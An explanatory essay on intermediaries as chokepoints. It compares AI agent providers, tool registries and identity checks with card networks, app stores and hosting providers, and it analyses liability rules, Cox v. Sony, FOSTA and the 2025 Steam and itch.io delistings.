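# AI agents and tool registries as chokepoints, compared with payment processors, app stores and hosting providers

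## What a chokepoint is and where an AI agent depends on one

An intermediary is a firm or service that others need in order to reach, pay or deal with each other. A chokepoint is an intermediary that is hard to avoid, so an activity can stop when it refuses. This is why governments, campaigners and companies have long put pressure on card networks, app stores and domain registries. AI agents, which take actions for a user such as browsing, sending messages or buying, now put new companies in a similar position. Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy an erotic comic that is lawful where she lives. The agent finds a shop and fills in the order, then reports only that the purchase did not go through, so she cannot tell who refused or why.

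An intermediary's refusal matters more when it is harder to go elsewhere. If a bookshop declines to stock a comic, the reader can go to another bookshop, but if a card network declines to carry payments for it, she has far fewer alternatives. A government, rights holder or campaign that wants an effective restriction therefore has to consider which intermediary to press. The one it chooses is the enforcement point, whether or not that intermediary has done anything wrong.

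Deplatforming is withdrawing a service from a person, a business or a kind of content. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* traces the practice, which is much older than the word, through American law on transport, communications, energy and banking. Nineteenth-century courts required innkeepers to accept all comers but let them turn away thieves and belligerents. A duty to serve, meaning a legal duty to accept customers unless there is a permitted reason to refuse, has therefore always had exceptions, and Sitaraman sees the main question as who writes them. Several intermediaries can also drop the same target almost at once, as in January 2021, when Amazon's cloud-hosting business and the Apple and Google app stores cut off Parler, a conservative social network.

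A refusal can be bad because it overblocks, meaning it stops lawful activity along with, or instead of, unlawful activity. It can also be pretextual, meaning its stated reason, such as safety or fraud, is not the real one. A fraud filter that stops the comic purchase because it treats every adult shop as suspicious is overblocking, which requires no ill will. A manager who blocks the purchase because he dislikes erotica, but records the reason as fraud, is using a pretext. The shopper sees the same message in both cases, which is a large part of why pretext is so hard to prove.

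### Why enforcers press third parties

The direct way to stop misconduct is to find and punish whoever commits it, but this is often slow or hopeless. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should also hold liable people who neither committed the wrong nor chiefly profited from it but could have prevented it. He used the term gatekeeper liability for holding private parties liable because they could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Auditors are the standard example, since a company will struggle to sell shares on false accounts if no auditor will sign them.

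Kraakman did not think this was always a good idea. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that authorities can realistically impose do not deter it.
2. Private gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
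4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

He also counted the cost to innocent third parties, whose own dealings with the gatekeeper get harder once it starts policing people.

The comic does not meet the first condition, because buying it is not misconduct. But the conditions about reliability and cost do not depend on whether the blocked activity is wrong. An intermediary that can cheaply and reliably stop the sale of counterfeit medicine can stop the sale of comics in the same way, so the features that make it a good gatekeeper for a court also make it attractive to someone with worse aims.

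Gatekeepers also differ in how much they know about their clients. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away based on a simple test, and chaperones, who can monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. A payment firm that refuses a whole category of shop is a bouncer. The company that runs a personal agent could be a chaperone, because it may handle every instruction the user gives.

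The internet made it more tempting to regulate through intermediaries. Zittrain argues that it gave individuals the power to do harm at a distance while staying hard to identify. Congress targeted individuals directly with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which let prosecutors charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works even if they made no money from it. Without a matching investment in enforcement, infringement did not return to its level before networks. Regulators turned instead to the companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material, or tried to change the technology itself. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, notes more generally that a third party may have better information, more resources or more authority over the conduct than the state. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) describes a more demanding version,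 in which regulators require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and to pressure or punish violators. Van Loo thinks this is a promising tool for regulators with few resources. If it is designed badly, it also gives private firms authority that nobody holds to account.

Laidlaw's deeper complaint is that Kraakman's idea of a gatekeeper focuses on the wrongdoer and leaves little room for the rights of everyone else who has to go through the gatekeeper. That seems right for online services, because if we judge a gatekeeper only by how much misconduct it stops, overblocking barely counts as a failure.

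Gatekeeping has a practical limit too. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain observed that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because newer file-sharing networks had no central service to shut down. He predicted that enforcers would ask software developers to write programs that the developers could recall or alter after users had them. When an AI agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider can change it overnight for everyone without a recall.

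### Watching a hub and cutting someone off

Kraakman's third condition depends on whether wrongdoers have somewhere else to go. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why they often have no alternative. They describe an economy as a network of nodes (banks, firms, computers) joined by ties, and argue that these networks tend to develop a few highly connected hubs because new members prefer to attach to nodes that already have many ties. A service is also worth more to each user when more people use it, and central nodes learn more than others, which attracts still more partners. Once users have settled on a hub, a better rival must persuade many of them to move together.

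Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks wanted something faster than telex, and nobody built it as an instrument of state power. Farrell and Newman also list Visa and Mastercard among the crucial intermediaries in global finance.

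A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Having one power does not guarantee having the other. In their account, the United States and its allies could do both through SWIFT, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information on its own, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

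The theory is about states, so it needs some care when applied to other actors. A campaign group has no jurisdiction over Visa, but it can use publicity, and hubs reduce the number of firms it must persuade. Farrell and Newman also exclude from the theory markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, so an intermediary that looks central today may be easy to replace.

For agents, the difference between watching and cutting off matters in practice. A payment firm that processes the sale of the comic sees the shop and the amount. The agent provider, the company that runs the agent and sets its rules, may hold the request in the shopper's own words, along with everything else she has asked for. An enforcer could get a list of buyers from the provider without blocking any sales.

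### The path of an agent's request

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts outside the conversation, and unlike ordinary software, it can work from a vague instruction.

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text. The model cannot open a shop's website by itself. It writes a command, and the software around it passes the command to a tool, an outside service or function such as a weather service, a calendar or a shop's ordering system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, so that developers do not have to write new connecting code for every pairing of application and service. Whoever offers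 a tool runs an "MCP server", a program that presents the tool's functions in the standard form. Agents or their makers can find these tools in a tool registry, which is a list of them. Some agent providers curate their own registry, usually called a directory.

The shopper's request can pass through six layers.

| Layer | What happens there | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| User | She states what she wants and sets limits | Approval of a purchase or of any step |
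| Agent provider and model | The model turns the request into steps, within the provider's rules | The whole task, or a kind of product for every user |
| Tool registry | The agent or its maker looks for a suitable tool | A listing, so that agents do not find the tool |
| Tool or website | The shop shows its goods and takes the order | All agents, this agent or this buyer |
| Identity check | Someone establishes which agent is acting, and for whom | Recognition of the agent or its user |
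| Payment | Banks and card networks move the money | The charge, or the shop as a customer |

Some requests don't pass through every layer. An agent that operates a web browser can go straight to the shop's site without using a registry, and many shops don't check anyone's identity until payment.

The provider's refusal comes earliest. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that guardrails built into an agent let a company block an action in advance, whether or not its rules are legitimate. They concede that determined attackers can get past such guardrails, but say most ordinary users cannot. A shop that loses a customer this way has nothing to appeal against because no order reached it, whereas a declined card leaves the shop with a record of the failed payment.

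Much depends on whom the agent works for. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They expect the first successful agents to be go-betweens that serve the companies controlling them, and they want developers to build representatives instead. They also expect that people will eventually have agents do most of what they now do online themselves. An agent would then know its user so well that switching to another would be painful, and its provider would be a chokepoint in the full sense. This is a forecast, but the incentives they describe are real.

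Registry owners decide which tools to list and remove, under rules that vary between registries. Websites have also begun to refuse agents openly. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shops on Amazon for users, alleging that the agent disguised itself as a human customer. Perplexity answered that Comet was acting as its user's authorised representative. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, proposes a sensible division between the two positions, in which the user's delegation determines whom an agent acts for and the platform's permission determines where it may act. On that view, a shopper's consent does not oblige a shop to let her agent in.

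These checks are called know-your-agent, after the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Chaffer writes that, at a minimum, they must establish which agent is acting, who authorised it and within what limits, and must leave a record that others can audit. Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's licence plate, and they stress that the person's name need not be public. A trusted party could hold it and disclose it only when the law requires. Someone still has to issue the identity, and Chaffer worries that if an agent's identity and standing depend on a few central registries, the agent can do only what those registries allow. These registries would list agents rather than tools, but agents would depend on them in the same way.

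Payment comes last. Card networks set their own rules, which the shop's bank passes on to the shop. A payment may be refused because of a contract the shopper has never seen.

For now she can easily avoid most of these layers by opening a browser and buying the comic herself. Visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure purchases by agents. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects figures on those purchases over the same holiday weekend. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture Song, put agents' share of US purchases below 1%. The payments company Adyen counted less than 0.5% of what it processed. The fraud-prevention firm Accertify also found well under 1%, but agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers in its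 sample, so they can already buy from many shops. These figures cover only shopping, and people use agents for much else. Oteh expects a share of around 10% by the next Cyber Monday, but Accenture's own January 2026 survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries gives some reason for doubt. While 74% said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, only 9% were open to letting one shop entirely on its own.

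## How liability rules lead intermediaries to block lawful activity

Payment firms and hosting companies worry about lawsuits and fines, and rarely have a view on erotic comics themselves. The rules on when they are liable for their customers' acts differ greatly between intermediaries, and strongly influence whether a shopper's order goes through.

### The arithmetic of refusing a customer

Suppose a comic shop puts $1,000,000 a year through a payment firm, which keeps 0.3%, or $3,000, after its costs. The firm thinks there is a 2% chance that some of the shop's sales will turn out to be unlawful and bring the firm a $200,000 penalty. The expected penalty is 2% of $200,000, or $4,000, which is more than the firm earns from the shop. A firm that considers only the money would drop the shop, even though there is a 98% chance of no penalty.

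An intermediary drops a customer when p × L > m, where p is the chance of a penalty, L is its size and m is the profit from that customer. The less it earns from a customer, the less risk it will accept. Suppose a firm earns 0.3% on a shop's $1 million in sales, or $3,000, and faces a possible penalty of $200,000. It will drop the shop if the chance of the penalty is above 1.5%. If it earned 3%, or $30,000, it would keep the shop until the chance passed 15%.

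A payment firm can gain by dropping lawful shops even when those shops lose far more than it gains. Suppose the firm has a hundred such shops and cannot tell which two will bring penalties. Dropping all of them gives up $300,000 in profit but avoids $400,000 in penalties, leaving the firm $100,000 better off. If each shop makes a 10% profit on $1 million in annual sales and cannot find another payment firm, the 98 lawful shops together lose $9.8 million a year. The firm's accounts include neither that loss nor the harm done by the two unlawful shops, except through the penalty, so a large penalty may still be justified if that harm is very great.

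The firm could instead review the shop more closely. If a $1,500 review cut the chance of a penalty to 0.5%, the expected penalty would fall to $1,000, and the firm would keep the shop and end the year $500 ahead. But a shop with a tenth of the sales brings in only $300 a year, which is less than the review costs. Firms are therefore most likely to drop small customers without reviewing them.

Lawsuits also cost money when the defendant wins. Even if the firm is certain to win, a 10% chance of a suit that costs $50,000 to defend has an expected cost of $5,000, which is more than the comic shop brings in.

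The model assumes a firm that refuses a lawful customer loses only the profit it would have made. If the customer could sue for the lost business, the firm would have to weigh that as well. Real firms seldom know p to within a percentage point, and they care about their reputation as well as fines. Still, the model can be used to compare legal regimes by how each one affects the chance of a penalty, its size and the cost of a wrongful refusal.

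### From near-immunity to strict duties

American law gives the strongest protection to online services that carry other people's words. Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have used it to dismiss claims of defamation, negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). A service loses the protection if it materially contributed to what makes the content illegal. Otherwise its risk of liability is close to zero for most claims, and it has little legal reason to remove anything. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed the protection for certain claims about sex trafficking and prostitution.

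Section 230 also protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable, even if the Constitution protects the speech. This reduces the service's legal risk when it wrongly removes material. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have held that a service does not act in good faith if it removes something for pretextual or anticompetitive reasons. However, the person whose material was removed still has to prove pretext.

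The protection became less certain in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that section 230 is a defence against liability and does not make a service immune from suit. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Section 230* coverage that the law's real benefit was ending baseless cases as early as possible. Given the cost of defending a case, he seems right to worry, since a small service may remove lawful posts to avoid a case it would win.

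Section 230 does not cover intellectual property. Congress set separate rules for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 512, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, contains four safe harbours, which are rules that shield an intermediary from liability for its users' acts, often on conditions. There is one each for companies that transmit material, keep temporary copies (caching), host material for users, and point to it through links or directories. For hosts and directories, the main condition is notice and takedown, which means that when a copyright owner reports infringing material, the company must promptly remove it or disable access. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that an access provider has nothing to take down, because it hears of an infringement only after it has happened. But to qualify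 for a safe harbour, all four kinds of company need a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

Copyright takedown rules favour the person who complains. A notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but the penalty of perjury applies only to the claim that the sender may act for the copyright owner. Someone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages, but someone who makes an honest mistake does not. A company that removes material in good faith is generally not liable for doing so, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

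To keep this protection, hosts must also tell the user about the removal. The user can then send a counter-notice with a name, address and telephone number, a statement under penalty of perjury and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant goes to court first. A comic artist with a valid answer to the complaint can therefore spend two weeks offline. If a directory removes a link to her shop, the statute doesn't require it to notify her or restore the link.

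The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) uses similar tiers but covers every kind of illegal content. A conduit, such as an internet access provider, is exempt from liability if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change what it carries. A caching service must also remove its copy promptly once it learns that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered the original's removal. A host is exempt if it does not know about the illegal content, or if it acts promptly once it does. A user's notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That should lower p for doubtful cases such as the comic. The Act also gives users the right to be given reasons for a decision and to appeal it.

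Financial law is much stricter. Under US sanctions law, a bank that processes a payment for a sanctioned person can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know who the person was. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum penalty per violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, about $378,000 in 2025. Anti-money-laundering law imposes continuing duties on US banks, which must identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. Banks may not tell a customer about such a report, so a bank that closes an account after filing one may be unable to explain its decision fully. This makes it hard to tell whether the bank's caution is honest or a pretext.

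| Regime | What triggers liability | What the intermediary must do | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Helping to create the unlawful content | Very little | Mostly the cost of defending suits |
| FOSTA exception (US) | Breaking certain sex-trafficking and prostitution laws | No set procedure | Damages and prosecution |
| Copyright, access provider (US) | Inducing infringement, tailoring a service to it, or profiting directly from infringement it can control | To keep the safe harbour, terminate repeat infringers | Up to $150,000 per work if wilful |
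| Copyright, host or directory (US) | The same | To keep the safe harbour, also remove material after notice | Up to $150,000 per work if wilful |
| Digital Services Act, conduit (EU) | Starting, choosing or altering the transmission | Obey orders from courts and authorities | Liability under national law |
| Digital Services Act, caching (EU) | Keeping a copy after learning that the original has gone | Remove the copy promptly | Liability under national law |
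| Digital Services Act, hosting (EU) | Knowing of illegal content and not acting promptly | Remove it, accept notices, give reasons | Liability under national law, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breach of duties |
| Sanctions (US) | Dealing with a sanctioned party, even unknowingly | Screen customers and block payments | A penalty for each violation |
| Anti-money-laundering law (US) | Weak controls or missed reports | Identify, monitor and report | Fines and prosecution |

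The comic shop may depend on companies in several of these rows. A host with a generous safe harbour can keep the shop's site online while a bank with strict duties closes the shop's account.

### *Cox v. Sony* and the limits of knowledge

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), decided on 25 March, the Supreme Court greatly narrowed the conditions that trigger copyright liability. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal sharing of songs and traces it to an internet address. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

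Cox escalated its response as an account accumulated infringement notices. It sent a warning after the second notice, then cut off access until the subscriber responded, then required a telephone call. After 13 notices, a subscriber could lose service permanently. Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying. Sony pointed to messages in which Cox employees preferred to protect revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement.

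Under the model, a company that thought a penalty unlikely would make those terminations. Cox loses monthly revenue when it cuts off a paying subscriber for sharing songs, but not when it cuts off one who doesn't pay.

Cox was still penalised. It could not use the safe harbour because an appeals court had already found its termination policy inadequate. A jury found it liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 per work. Such damages grow with the number of songs and do not depend on what Cox earned from the people who shared them, so L can far exceed m.

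On appeal, the Fourth Circuit rejected Sony's theory of vicarious liability, which requires a direct profit from the infringement, because Cox charged the same flat fee whatever its subscribers did. The court accepted Sony's theory of contributory liability, reasoning that it was enough to supply a service while knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe. It ordered a new assessment of damages.

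The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that a copyright owner can show this intent in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as the makers of the Grokster file-sharing software did when they marketed it for that use. Or it can show that the provider sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Internet access has such uses. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Sony objected that this rule would leave the DMCA safe harbour with no effect, and Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defences and does not itself make these providers liable.

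Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new test too narrow. She would have kept open the older doctrine of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from specific knowledge. Her example is a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone. Cox knew much less. A notice identified a connection, which might belong to a family, a university residence or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers, but not the person who infringed. An agent provider that holds a user's written instructions could not claim the same ignorance, so its liability might differ under the two opinions.

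She also wrote that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection to a customer who says that the more scrupulous company in town cut him off after years of piracy. Cox's own lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would have no effect under this rule. Her account of the incentives seems accurate, but the rule also protects innocent subscribers, because access providers now have little legal reason to disconnect anyone. The digital-rights group EFF had stressed the risk to innocent people, since a household can lose its internet access over an accusation against one member. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) fault the majority's treatment of precedent and of the word "intent", but warn critics not to lose sight of the larger picture.

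The ruling's effect on how hosts behave is less clear. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, expects no material shift in online enforcement and thinks platforms would be unwise to ignore notices. A company that already has a takedown system can keep the safe harbour's protection at little extra cost. Trademark owners can still rely on an older and potentially broader rule, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. A host could therefore still be liable for a shop that sells counterfeit comics with a famous publisher's logo.

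Copyright owners who lose one enforcement point look for another. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress may need to overturn *Cox v. Sony* or make access providers block certain websites. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the ruling left the cooperative system in place. Lawmakers were already considering a site-blocking bill in April, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Eyes Unified Pirate Site-Blocking Bill After Supreme Court Copyright Decision* (2026). Similar bills failed in 2012 after hundreds of websites went dark for a day in protest. Blocking sites would spare accused subscribers, but it would also cut off everyone's access to any lawful material on those sites.

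### What happened after FOSTA

FOSTA is the closest thing to a test of what happens when Congress narrows an immunity. It removed section 230 as a defence to certain civil claims and state charges, and it created a federal crime of running an online platform to promote or facilitate prostitution. In March 2018, days after the Senate passed the bill, the classifieds site Craigslist closed its whole US personals section, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The section had carried ordinary dating advertisements as well as commercial ones, so the closure blocked lawful activity before any court had applied the law.

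The Government Accountability Office's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision once and that no court had awarded damages under it. From 2014 to 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms, mostly under other laws. Many operators had moved their platforms overseas, and the police found it harder to gather tips and evidence. A Brookings analysis adds that sex workers lost websites they had used to advertise and communicate, and that studies suggest the law probably put them at greater risk.

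GAO could not attribute the upheaval to FOSTA alone, because federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest such site, the same month the law took effect. The Craigslist closure is better evidence for the model because it came before both events. A single prosecution in three years suggests that p was small, but even a small p was enough reason for a site that earned little or nothing from personal advertisements to stop carrying them.

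### How often takedowns are wrong

Researchers have tested hosts by sending them complaints that any careful reader would reject. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom placed an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on sites at ten internet providers and complained in the name of an invented society. Seven providers removed the text, and one gave the complainant its customer's personal details. For *Intermediary Liability in India* (2012), Rishabh Dara sent flawed notices to seven intermediaries, and six removed more than the law required. These samples are far too small to give an error rate, but they show that many of the intermediaries did not check the complaints.

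Larger studies look at real notices. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter's *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006) examined nearly 900 notices and found that about 30% raised an obvious question for a court, such as fair use. Of the notices asking Google to remove links from its index, 57% came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. A competitor may have a real copyright claim, but the figure shows how useful the procedure is to someone with another motive.

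*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests made over six months, almost all of them to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material did not match the work the sender said it infringed, which would be about 4.5 million requests across the full set. Altogether, 28.4% raised clear questions about their validity. The researchers judged the requests mainly from the documents, so the 28.4% are doubtful requests, not proven mistakes, and Google did not necessarily grant them all. Even so, the right to contest a takedown seems a weak corrective, because the service providers interviewed for the study reported that users rarely filed counter-notices.

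These errors happen because a company that removes lawful material loses at most one user's business, while a company that ignores a valid notice risks its safe harbour. With millions of requests, no company can afford the $1,500 review for each one.

### Victims without a remedy

A serious objection to intermediary immunity is that people harmed by online content may have nobody to sue if the wrongdoer is anonymous, abroad or penniless. A 2026 California Assembly resolution urges Congress to end section 230 over two years, and links the demand to a day of remembrance for victims of social media harms. It quotes Justice Thomas's complaint that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it might bring liability. The Sunset Section 230 Act, from senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, would repeal the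 section.

Repeal would not by itself make anyone liable. The Congressional Research Service points out that a victim would still have to show that the platform had broken some other law. It adds that some providers might remove anything risky, others might carry on if they thought lawsuits unlikely, and others might stop moderating so that they could say they knew nothing. Small platforms with little revenue per user seem the most likely to remove too much.

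The risk of overblocking depends heavily on the conduct that a new law targets. S. 1829, a Senate bill listed in Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*, would let victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material. Because such material is never lawful, the risk is smaller than it was with FOSTA, though the word "recklessly" could still make platforms wary of family photographs or medical images. Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* describes a proposal by Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute to keep Section 230 immunity but make it conditional on privacy, transparency and interoperability duties. This would give platforms no new reason to remove lawful speech, but it would not let injured people sue for damages.

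Lawmakers could instead require removal only after a court has found the material unlawful. The comic would then stay up until someone won a case against it, but so would a stolen intimate photograph, even though its subject needs it taken down sooner.

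## How card networks pass rules down to shops

Besides the liability rules that legislatures and courts make, a shop that takes cards must obey rules that the card networks write, even though it has no contract with any network. Those rules reach the shop through a chain of firms, any of which can refuse a sale.

### The payment chain

When the shopper's agent enters her card number for a $20 comic, the payment normally goes like this:

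1. The shop sends the card details to its processor, a firm such as Stripe that connects shops to the card system.
2. The processor forwards the request to the acquiring bank, or acquirer, which accepts card payments on the shop's behalf.
3. The acquirer sends it over the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper her card.
4. The issuer approves or declines the charge, and its answer travels back the same way within seconds.
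5. The issuer later pays the acquirer, and the shop receives the $20 minus everyone's fees.

One company can do more than one of these jobs. Enforcement depends on who has a contract with whom. Mastercard licenses banks, which it calls its customers, while shops have contracts with an acquirer, a processor or both. Mastercard therefore doesn't fine a comic shop directly. Under the rulebook that applied in July 2025, each acquirer was responsible for any breach by its shops (Mastercard, 2025). If Mastercard notifies an acquirer of a problem at one of a shop's locations, the acquirer has to fix it at all of them.

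The rule that mattered most in 2025 was Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, on "illegal or brand-damaging transactions". It bars illegal sales and any sale that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, thinks may harm its goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks. This includes any product that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", such as images of nonconsensual sex, bestiality and the sexual exploitation of a minor, and any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable to sell in connection with its brand. Some of this wording resembles the US Supreme Court's test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). Under that test, a court decides, and a work with serious literary, political or scientific value is not obscene either, whereas Mastercard applies its own rule, which mentions only artistic value.

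An acquirer that doesn't promptly stop a breach, or that receives repeated notices, may have to pay for an audit and a penalty of $200,000 for each offending shop. The penalty can instead be $2,500 a day if the acquirer proves that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. The daily rate would take 80 days to reach $200,000, so acquirers can save money by watching their shops closely and catching problems early. The earlier comic shop example assumed a $200,000 penalty, and a risk of just over 1.5% was enough for the payment firm to drop the shop.

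Acquirers can pass these fines on to the shop, according to LegitScript, a company that checks merchants for payment firms. The shop can also lose its account and end up on MATCH, a list of terminated merchants that Mastercard manages. According to PayCompass, processors and acquirers everywhere use the list to assess risk, and an entry lasts five years. Each entry has a reason code, such as identity theft or illegal transactions. A shop that one bank drops may therefore struggle to find another, even one that would have judged it differently on its own.

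Online adult shops are expensive to serve from the start because Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) puts them in a special registration programme, with fees, alongside gambling sites and sellers of tobacco and medicines. Mastercard also runs an anti-piracy policy, with a referral form, together with the programme that enforces its ban on brand-damaging sales. Copyright owners can no longer put much pressure on access providers after *Cox v. Sony*, but they can still refer cases to Mastercard.

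Each firm in the chain adds some caution of its own because the rule is vague, and reading it too generously may lead to a fine, while reading it too strictly loses only a little business. Suppose the acquirer refuses 10% of the lawful products that Mastercard would have accepted, and the processor and then the online store each refuse 10% of what remains. Only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the products, or about 73%, reach the shopper.

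### Steam and itch.io in July 2025

Steam, which Valve owns, is a large online store for PC games. Itch.io is a smaller one that many independent developers use. In April 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the objectification of women and the sexualisation of girls, asked both stores to ban *No Mercy*, a game with rape and incest themes, according to Dodds in *Financial companies shouldn’t be in this position*. The game's developers withdrew it from Steam after the protests.

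Collective Shout then reported finding almost 500 other Steam games tagged with rape or incest. Caitlin Roper, its campaigns manager, said the group turned to payment firms because Steam had never replied, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. On 11 July the group published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover, Paysafe and the Japan Credit Bureau. Eneba quotes its central demand, that the companies immediately stop processing payments on Steam, itch.io and any similar platform. This would affect far more than the games in question, because a store that can't take cards can't sell its other games either.

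On 15 July Valve barred content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers, particularly certain kinds of adult content, and began removing games at once. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports Valve's explanation that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam. If the disputed games bring in a thousandth of a store's sales, dropping them is cheaper whenever the store thinks it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all its card payments over the same period. Valve didn't answer 404 Media's questions about where developers could find more detail on the processors' standards.

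Itch.io went further. On 23 July it de-indexed every game marked as adult, removing them from its search results and main pages. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, announced an audit of the whole catalogue, and Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors* reports that some titles would be removed permanently. Dodds puts the number of games affected across the stores at more than 20,000. They included *Mouthwashing*, an acclaimed Swedish horror game about the consequences of rape. Itch.io probably hid so much because it is small. It had no quick way to check thousands of games against a standard nobody had spelled out, and little bargaining power with companies the size of Stripe and PayPal.

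### How each firm pointed to another

On 1 August Mastercard denied responsibility, saying it had "not evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on these platforms and allowed all lawful purchases on its network. Valve replied the same day in a statement printed in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, without success. Mastercard had instead communicated with processors and their acquiring banks, and the processors had contacted Valve. Valve told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute legal games, but they rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

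Mastercard's rules can lead to games being removed without Mastercard looking at any of them, because it leaves that work to acquirers and penalises them if they get it wrong. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* cites Mastercard's description of itself as a technology provider and network, not an issuer or acquirer. Collective Shout had only written a letter, the processors could say they were only applying Mastercard's rule, and Valve could say the processors had left it no real choice. Stripe told itch.io that it couldn't support sexually explicit content because of restrictions from its banking partners, although card networks generally allow such content with registration and controls.

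Mastercard's statement about lawful purchases doesn't fit its rulebook. Rule 5.12.7 covers lawful sales as well as unlawful ones, and PC Gamer notes that the removed games were legal in the United States, though some may be illegal elsewhere. The rulebook also requires platforms with third-party sellers to check that sales are legal and take place "in an ethical manner". An earlier edition (Mastercard, 2022) already had a Rule 5.12.7 with the same title, so a GamingOnLinux reader was mistaken to conclude from the later edition's date, 3 June 2025, that Mastercard had added the rule weeks before the campaign.

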